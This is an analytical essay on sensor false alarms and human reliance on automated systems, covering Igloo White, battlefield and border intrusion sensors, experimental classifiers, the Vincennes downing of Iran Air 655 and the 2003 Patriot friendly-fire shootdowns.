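The Seventh Air Force claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71, a total that was hard to believe. Task Force Alpha's analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time, so the claims amounted to six times the fleet in under seven months. Repairs could explain part of the difference, since crews could hit the same truck repeatedly. Replacements could also explain part of it, but North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force earlier in the war, later said that claims had at times been double the total truck inventory.

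According to an Air Force Magazine article quoted in flyingpenguin's *USAF Operation Igloo White*, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%. This discount, which the article calls arbitrary, was a correction for exaggeration rather than a measurement. Cutting the 1970–71 total by 75% would leave about 5,200 trucks, still more than the estimated fleet.

Estimates of the cargo that got through differed even more. The Seventh Air Force initially reported that 11.7% of the 60,158 tons entering Laos that season had got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office analysing the war, thought that more than two thirds of the cargo sent down the trail had reached the battlefield. The calculation started from an uncertain estimate of what had entered Laos. In an earlier campaign, analysts corrected a 38% underestimate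 after discovering a new pipeline and learning that important sensor strings had failed early.

The sensors' misses became clear only in March 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery that the system had largely failed to report. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, asked how it had missed so many. The analyst C. V. Sturdevant replied that the sensors had not failed. The mistake was to assume that they covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Americans knew about. A year earlier, the Seventh Air Force had estimated that the sensors covered 3.5% of the motorable roads in Laos. Analysts who assumed there was little traffic on the trail because the display showed little were making an error of omission.

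### The Battlefield Anti-Intrusion System

Unlike Igloo White, a later US test had an independent record of where the "enemy" was. The Battlefield Anti-Intrusion System (BAIS) combines seismic and acoustic sensors with a hand-held monitor to warn an infantry platoon in a quiet area that someone is approaching. It produced too many detections around airfields and other busy places. In *Force Protection Joint Experiment (FPJE) Battlefield Anti-Intrusion System (BAIS) Sensors Data Analysis*, Barngrover, Laird and colleagues (2009) logged every detection during a military exercise, along with the positions of the troops playing the opposing force.

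The sensor examines its signals over a rolling ten-second period. If a signal exceeds the threshold, software classifies the source as personnel, vehicle, wheeled vehicle, tracked vehicle or unknown, and sends a report. The researchers counted a report as a false positive if no member of the opposing force was within a set distance of the sensor. They took the distances from the manual: 50 metres for personnel, 250 for wheeled vehicles and 350 for the rest.

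Of 2,500 detections, 85.4% were false positives, so the positive predictive value was 14.6%, about the same as the imaginary cargo scanner's. The share of false positives varied with the label the software assigned.

| Label given by the sensor | Detections | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 186 | 77.4% |
| Vehicle | 1,262 | 87.7% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 856 | 94.0% |
| Tracked vehicle | 13 | 84.6% |
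| Unknown | 183 | 84.2% |

The opposing force had no tracked vehicles, so all 13 reports in that row were mislabelled. Yet the scoring counted two of them as correct because someone from the opposing force was within 350 metres. The test therefore measured whether the sensor reported something when the opposing force was near, not whether it identified what was there.

Many of the false positives were probably correct detections of vehicles missing from the log. The log omitted traffic on a nearby highway, staff driving around the site, and unmanned vehicles that other researchers were testing there. A sensor that correctly reported a staff member's car therefore received the same score as one set off by thunder. Both are false alarms to a guard watching for an attack, but they need different remedies. Better signal processing might filter out thunder, but dismissing the car as harmless requires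 knowing whose it is.

Barngrover and colleagues then added a simple filter that let a detection through only if the same sensor had given the same classification a minimum number of times, from two to seven, within a period of up to 60 seconds. They reasoned that an intruder takes longer than ten seconds to cross a sensor's coverage, which is up to 350 metres wide, and so should trigger the sensor repeatedly, while a passing aircraft or a gust of wind might trigger it only once.

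The filter cut false positives substantially, but it also blocked some genuine detections. Lengthening the period let through more false positives and more genuine detections. Requiring more than three detections brought little further improvement. Some settings, such as four detections in ten seconds, blocked everything because the sensor sends at most one report every ten seconds.

Waiting for three reports ten seconds apart also takes at least 20 seconds, in which a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres, nearly the full width of the sensor's coverage. The filter works better against slow intruders, and it does not remove persistent noise, such as steady road traffic.

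The unfiltered sensors had no false negatives, but the analysis only checked whether the opposing force was near when a sensor logged a detection, so it would have missed anyone who passed without setting one off. The false negatives in the results therefore seem to be mainly those the filter created, and the number of people the sensors themselves missed is unknown. The researchers compared the filter settings on data from the exercise itself, which does not show how well the best setting would work at another base. They left out the system's optional infrared and magnetic modules because these have a higher detection rate and far fewer false alarms, so the 85.4% applies only to the basic sensor.

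### Alarms on the US border

Border sensors offer a civilian comparison, with many more alarms and a person sent to investigate them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) examined the Border Patrol's buried sensors, most of them seismic or magnetic. An alert automatically opened a computer record. A dispatcher radioed an agent, who checked the site and reported back, and the dispatcher entered the cause.

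The inspectors took all the records from five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005, in three sectors on the Mexican border and three on the Canadian border.

| Source of the alert | Alerts | Arrest | Crossing detected, no arrest | Cause found, no crossing | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, southwest | 29,710 | 0.8% | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Sensors, north | 2,077 | 0.2% | under 1% | 92% | 7% |
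| Cameras, southwest | 155 | 57% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Mostly sightings by people, southwest | 780 | 49% | 4% | 40% | 7% |

The review also states that more than 90% of responses to sensor alerts turned out to be false alarms, but that figure covers only alerts with a known cause. In the southwest, 38% of alerts had a known cause, and about 92% of those came from things such as local traffic, trains, animals or faulty equipment. The cause of the remaining 62% of alerts was unknown. The share of all alerts that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 4%, if every unexplained alert was false, to about two thirds, if every one was a crossing.

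The inspector general reasoned that few of the unresolved alerts were crossings, since few of the resolved ones were. This assumes that the two groups were alike, but they may have differed. An agent who arrives late can still easily identify a train or a herd of cattle, but not a person who has walked on. Crossings may therefore be more common among the unresolved alerts, though the records don't show by how much.

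The sensors in a southwestern sector gave an alert every 44 seconds on average. If an agent needed half an hour to drive to a sensor and look around, the sector would need about 41 agents on duty at all times just to check alerts. In the north, an alert came every ten minutes, and agents found the cause of 93% of them because they had time to investigate. The northern sensors were no more accurate, since almost every alert with a known cause was false.

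The records cannot show what share of alerts anyone investigated. "Unidentified" meant that an agent might have investigated but had reported nothing, while "Not Available" meant that an agent had investigated but had no result yet. One southwestern sector used "Unidentified" 10,252 times and "Not Available" three times, while another used "Not Available" 7,503 times and never used "Unidentified". Sectors also differed in which events they recorded, and none of the sector officials interviewed said they analysed how accurate the alerts were.

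The Border Patrol had planned to have cameras confirm the sensors' alerts. In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that a camera would turn automatically towards a triggered sensor. By 2005, after more than $429 million of spending on the programme, dispatchers still had to turn the cameras by hand. At one site a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, with three keyboards. There were only 255 working camera sites, so most sensors had no camera nearby.

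Dispatchers opened a record for a camera alert only after they had seen something suspicious, whereas a sensor opened one every time it went off. The 57% arrest rate for camera alerts therefore does not mean that cameras were nearly 70 times as accurate as sensors. The records also do not indicate when dispatchers used a camera to check a sensor, so they cannot be used to measure how much camera confirmation helped.

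Later audits found that the measurement problem persisted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Border Security* (2006) that unresolved issues justified re-evaluating the surveillance programme. Its *Southwest Border Security* covers the cameras, radars and sensors that the Border Patrol had installed by October 2017. GAO found that the Border Patrol had made progress in deployment but still needed to improve its data and assess whether the technology was effective.

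When an alert on the border goes unresolved, someone may cross unseen, but nobody fires in response. In Laos, a Commando Bolt crew could bomb the coordinates without anyone having seen what was there.

### Classifiers on new ground

Machine-learning software could reduce these false alarms by learning from recordings to tell an animal or a car from an intruder, but researchers first need to know what caused each recorded signal. *Event Detection and Classification for Long Range Sensing of Elephants* (2025) labelled seismic recordings by finding the minutes when footfalls were visible on video. It tested its classifiers separately on partly tamed elephants in controlled settings, on wild elephants in their habitat, and on wild elephants in places that included human activity. Separate tests matter because a single average can hide a poor result in the noisiest setting.

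*A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization* (2025) tested a classifier on a buried optical fibre, which works like a long row of vibration sensors. The trial, in Zhengzhou, China, aimed to stop diggers damaging cables and pipes. The classifier sorted vibrations into eight classes and got 4.7% wrong. But the recordings included only 42 samples of background noise, against 334 of moving excavators, although background noise is almost everything the system records on a real cable.

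Even a perfect score on 42 background samples would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. A working system would need a far lower rate. If it checked each ten-metre section of a ten-kilometre cable every ten seconds, it would make 8.64 million checks a day, and one error per 10,000 checks would produce 864 false alarms daily. The Zhengzhou figure also comes from a single installation, so it does not show how the classifier would perform in different soil.

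*Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026) measured how a related technology performed at new sites. Ground-penetrating radar is a survey instrument rather than an unattended sensor, but it also depends on the soil. The researchers trained software to recognize normal ground at one site and flag anything unusual as a possible tunnel, then used the same alarm threshold at two others. At one, the software wrongly flagged 1.6% of the radar samples, the same as at the first site. At the other, where the soil was irrigated, it wrongly flagged 9.3%. The researchers attribute the increase to radar reflecting off the boundary between the wet upper layer and the drier soil below.

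Another scoring method, which used the whole depth of the ground, flagged only 2.2% of the samples at the irrigated site but was much worse at finding the tunnel at the first site. Retraining the software on the irrigated ground cut its false alarm rate to 3.6%. Resetting the threshold using a short survey of that ground worked almost as well, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The samples from the new sites contained only normal ground, so these results do not measure how many tunnels the software would miss there after the change.

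Resetting the threshold is the easier remedy for a military unit, but the unit must first survey the sensors' normal readings during a period when it knows that nobody is passing them. It can do this around its own base. Along an enemy's supply route, it might record the enemy's traffic as normal, and heavy rain could make the survey out of date.

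## The inquiry into the Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's position, height and IFF replies second by second, so investigators could establish what the crew had fired at. This was rarely possible for alarms from ground sensors. The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian code, although the crew had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

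Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report, with comments by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, had acted reasonably on the information he received, but they disagreed about which errors mattered. They also belonged to the chain of command responsible for the ship, so their judgments of blame warrant caution. The tape data are better supported, because the crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, also saw the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code.

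### Why the crew expected an attack

The US Navy was escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, on which someone had switched off the audible radar warning. Afterwards, commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for the first shot before defending their ships.

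In April 1988, during a battle with American ships, Iranian fighters flew from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there. The F-14 was designed to fight other aircraft, but American intelligence thought Iran might have adapted it to attack ships. Intelligence reports also warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

Standing instructions required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An Iranian airliner therefore received a hostile label before anyone had evidence about it, and Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown. The crews' recent experience could also mislead them about how common airliners were. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet a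 single regional control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

Flight 655 was due to leave Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 9:50 Iranian time but took off at 10:17. On each of the two previous mornings, an F-14 patrol from the same airfield had begun at 10:30, so the airliner left closer to that time than to its own scheduled departure. A sailor on the *Vincennes* checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes this partly to the darkness of the control room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

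The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One had fired near the ship's helicopter, and Rogers had pursued the boats into Iranian waters. The *Vincennes* opened fire on them at 10:13, four minutes before the airliner took off. An aircraft heading towards the ship from an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft could easily look like support for the gunboats.

### Seven minutes and eight seconds

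The table sets the tape data beside the crew's actions. Distances are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

| Iranian time | Range and altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Began radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF reply and an F-14 |
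| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Asked the task force commander to agree to an attack at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, began telling the captain that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched the first of two missiles |
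| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing the battle with the gunboats. At 10:20 the forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, throwing books and loose equipment around the control room. Rogers kept his large display on the boats and relied on an air-warfare officer beside him for information about aircraft. The large displays could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles.

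At 10:21 this officer radioed the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. The commander agreed to the attack, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no working live data link, so he could not check the identification. Another officer in the control room suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Reports that the aircraft was descending began at about 15 miles. Crowe estimated that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report.

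Fogarty listed 16 considerations behind the decision to fire. A few were wrong, including that the aircraft was descending and had sent a military IFF reply. Most of the others were true but fitted an airliner bound for Dubai about as well as an attacker, so they should barely have changed the odds that the aircraft was hostile. It had left an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, was heading towards the ship, emitted no detectable radar and did not answer warnings. The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. The *Vincennes* also called on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor it.

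Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three to four miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide air corridor, because the airliners he had seen usually kept to the centre.

### A military reply on a civilian track

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft. At 10:20 the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment. Aegis was also interrogating tracks automatically every minute, and it recorded only the correct Mode 3 code for the airliner.

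According to the Department of Defense report, the supervisor was using a separate interrogation device that displayed replies from a chosen area, called a range gate. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the range gate stayed near Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals much farther than usual, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have sent the reply. Nobody identified that aircraft, but the explanation accounts for both the code and its absence from the tapes.

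Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display. Crist wrote that this entry formed "a positive, authoritative identification". The display showed one person's inference in the same way as the system's own measurements. The airliner's civilian code did not correct the mistake, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes too.

Crowe argued that the mistaken reply was not critical, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the standing instruction endangered the airliner as much as the mistaken reply did, and a better IFF device might not have saved it.

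### The view from USS Sides

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and had a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the aircraft described as an F-14 but judged it no threat. He told investigators that its course would not bring it close to the *Sides*, that it was not emitting radar signals, and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He also had his crew point a missile radar at it, which might have made a fighter react. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. Some of the crew had thought so too and said they reported it, but the officer they named did not remember hearing them.

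Both captains knew that the aircraft was silent and was not emitting fighter radar signals. Carlson took this as evidence that it was an airliner, while Rogers thought an F-14 might have switched its radar off. Carlson's judgment was better, but he also risked less by waiting, because the aircraft was not flying at his ship and his crew was not in a gun battle.

Carlson did not pass on his conclusion. Cox writes that Carlson assumed the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. His assumption, made aboard another ship, may be the clearest example of excessive trust in Aegis that day. If Carlson had spoken, Rogers might still have fired, but he would have heard a judgment from outside his own control room.

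### The track number hypothesis

The wrong IFF reply explains why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14, but not why they thought it was descending. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers, suggests that the crew were reading another aircraft's data.

The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft over the shared data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and switched to 4131 without alerting the operators. Another American ship then assigned the freed number, 4474, to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When a British warship, HMS *Manchester*, joined the link at 10:21, it passed the A-6's track to the *Vincennes*. Rogers recalled asking "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. On this account, somebody typed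 the old number and told him the aircraft was descending at about 450 knots.

Cox presents the mix-up as fact, and the tapes support part of the story. They record the change of track number and the arrival of the second 4474, and they show that an operator on the *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds during the minute beginning at 10:22. The readout showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, but the tapes show it never exceeded about 385.

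The timing is harder to reconcile. Aegis dropped the second 4474 track forty seconds after the operator called it up, at about 10:23:45 at the latest. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about that moment. The A-6's data could therefore have caused some of the operators' earlier confusion, but the track was gone by the time the last reports of a descent reached Rogers. Those reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who remembered noticing the change to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. The coordinator was also calling out the airliner's range, and the A-6 was about 100 miles farther off.

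Dotterway's statistical analysis adds little to the tape evidence. It separates the crew's recollections into those close to the airliner's recorded track and those far from it, then finds that the two groups show different flight paths. This sorting would tend to produce two paths whatever caused the errors. Nobody can answer Rogers's question, because the ship did not record conversations on its internal voice circuits, and the tapes do not show what the captain or the air-warfare officer did at their consoles.

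The official inquiry did not settle the role of the track numbers. Fogarty ruled out a track "crossover" on the ground that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not address the reuse of 4474. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, reports Rogers's claim that the investigators had been told about the track numbers. The official chronology lists the key events, but Fogarty's conclusions do not connect them. Roberts also cites journalists who said that the investigators had not interviewed commanders on the USS *Forrestal*, which she identifies as the A-6's carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

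### Other explanations for the false descent

Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator may have called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers on the readout. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, so the figures would have looked or sounded alike. After that, the range fell while the altitude rose. The coordinator remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would report after mistaking miles for thousands of feet.

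This explanation fits the coordinator's reports better than the A-6 does, but it cannot explain the speeds that witnesses remembered. Several people also remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched one such memory to the falling airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit. The witnesses who agreed that the aircraft was descending may therefore have been mistaken for different reasons.

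Fogarty also asked Navy medical experts why the crew's accounts differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. He called one form of this distortion "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously make the evidence fit it. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking and may have misread the altitude as a result.

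Stress can explain why a trained operator confused two numbers and why nobody corrected him. It is hard to test as an explanation of the whole event, because almost any mistake that matches a person's expectations can count as scenario fulfillment. Rogers rejected this explanation. Roberts quotes a passage from Rogers's memoir in which a medical team calls it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would distort the data in the same way.

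That objection would be stronger if the five had reached their conclusions separately. They worked in one room and could hear one another over shared voice circuits. The coordinator repeated the warnings whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly shouting by the end. Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but that it was unclear whether they had formed that view independently. As with sensors that share a cause of error, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be.

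The three senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it settled the decision to fire, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone.

### Distrust of the machine, or poor design

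Kahn and colleagues label the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion. The label fits the altitude error well enough, since the correct figure was available throughout, but it does not fit the misidentification of the aircraft. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Aegis supplied a position, a speed, an altitude and an inconclusive IFF code. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to reject.

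There is also little sign that the officers distrusted the system. The air-warfare officer could have seen the rising altitude on his console, but according to Crist he never checked it. He trusted his colleagues too much. He told investigators that he had worked with the people making the reports and "had no reason to doubt them".

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for the cause in software development decisions made years before the ship sailed. Much US military software is developed through a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system, and operators test it near the end. By then, Ding argues, major changes are too difficult or expensive. Operators may receive confusing displays, weaknesses they would have noticed earlier stay hidden, and known faults go uncorrected. Two older theories concentrate on systems already in service. Normal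 accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, while high reliability theory holds that well-run organizations can prevent them.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include one, so operators had to work this out themselves by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements included only one meeting of a few hours. GAO criticized the testing of Aegis in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. Crews in the sea tests could work out roughly when and from where the simulated threats would come. GAO had done its interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

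A climb indicator might have prevented the false reports of a descent, especially if it had appeared on the large display, as Crowe later recommended, but it would not have removed the F-14 label. The fixed range gate is stronger evidence for Ding's argument, because it let a reply from the airfield appear to belong to an aircraft that had already left. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the gate follow the selected track. If the track number hypothesis is correct, the lack of an alert when Aegis changed a number would be another design fault. But Ding's account leaves out the order to treat Iranian tracks as hostile and Rogers's decision to pursue the gunboats, neither of which came from the software.

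Automation bias is at most part of the explanation. The identification supervisor accepted a misleading reading from one device, which resembles an error of commission, but the same control room then overlooked accurate readings from another. Advice to trust the equipment less might have led the supervisor to question the IFF reply, but it would have given the air-warfare officer even less reason to check the altitude. Rogers, not the system, authorized the launch, and the task force commander had agreed to it, but both were relying on the same mistaken report.

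## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Aegis measured the Iranian airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked the reading. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's display was itself wrong. A US Army Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado bomber early on 23 March, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

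The US Army, US Central Command and the Royal Air Force (RAF) held inquiries, and the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's overall wartime performance. The Army's reports and the board's full report remain secret. Outsiders therefore rely on published summaries, journalists, and Hawley, whose laboratory studied the shootdowns in 2004 and who quotes some phrases from the Army's reports.

### How Patriot classifies a track

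A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where an officer and an assistant sit side by side at two screens. The computers work out each object's height, speed and path, and display their classification of it as a symbol. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the crew can also open a page of data that shows whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion.

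The batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. If it had labelled them hostile aircraft, the crews would probably have had to hold fire.

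An engineer at the Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, and its computer did nearly everything once someone had approved the start of an engagement. Hawley considers this reasonable for Safeguard but not for the Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and software confuses objects more easily. The Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence an otherwise automatic engagement.

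When the Army first deployed the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time to control each step by hand. The Army came to trust the mode after the war, believing that the results had been excellent. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles, but a congressional panel concluded a year later that they had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war.

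### False missiles before the first shootdown

Riggs saw the battalion's radar screens show nonexistent missiles and mark friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the news team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Soldiers and commanders said they had not seen false tracks like these before operating in Kuwait, and an officer wrote daily reports about them. A battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the war, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

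About 12 hours before the Tornado shootdown, a battery launched a missile at a target that did not exist. According to the battle log quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), the battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and the missile left before the crew could override the launch, although crews can in principle do so in automatic mode.

This launch is missing from the usual count of 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. If the log is right, at least three of 12 engagements were mistaken (25%), rather than two of 11 (18%). The U.S. Army did not mention false tracks when it announced the results of its investigation in December 2004.

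### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF Board of Inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet.

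The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The descending Tornado had matched the computer's flight profile for such missiles. That profile was very broad because the programmers had based it on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The RAF board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

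The crew's IFF equipment then interrogated the track in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, and got no reply. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Pilots had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but these airmen did not know theirs was broken.

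Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the fault had not affected Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The RAF board believed that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It said the poor connection might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

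The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board, and the Tornado's label would probably have changed with its flight path if they had waited. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but the board's is better supported, because the board shared information with the American investigators and Hawley gives no source for the shorter one. The difference affects how much anyone could have expected of the crew, who in a minute could have watched the track and perhaps radioed the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds could have done little except accept or reject the label.

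The American and British inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but they differed on the causes. US Central Command concluded that the Tornado was misidentified because its IFF failed, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but it listed the silent IFF as only one contributory factor, along with the broad missile profile, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries. The British account is more convincing, because transponders sometimes fail, and a system that treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile needs some other protection for friendly aircraft.

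Early reports also suggested that the airmen were to blame. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) stated that the Tornado had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft, and other accounts said that the crew had not switched on the IFF. The RAF board found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF.

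### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive reported that the Patriot's crew had left it running automatically so they could take cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, nobody was supervising the battery at the time.

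The Patriot's false alarm led the F-16, an aircraft from its own side, to attack it. The Defense Science Board wrote that the F-16 had attacked what was believed to be an enemy missile system, but pilots knew that a Patriot might target them. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as reporting that several aircrews had taken evasive action after a Patriot locked on, and had called radar planes to get the lock broken. The public accounts do not establish whether the F-16 pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one or fired to save himself from an American one.

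### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over central Iraq. They were near Karbala, where intelligence briefings had predicted attacks by missiles with chemical warheads. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's control centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded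 that it was heading for them, and each report made the operators more confident in the others.

Sources told Riggs that the track looked highly credible and unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at the second battery's position.

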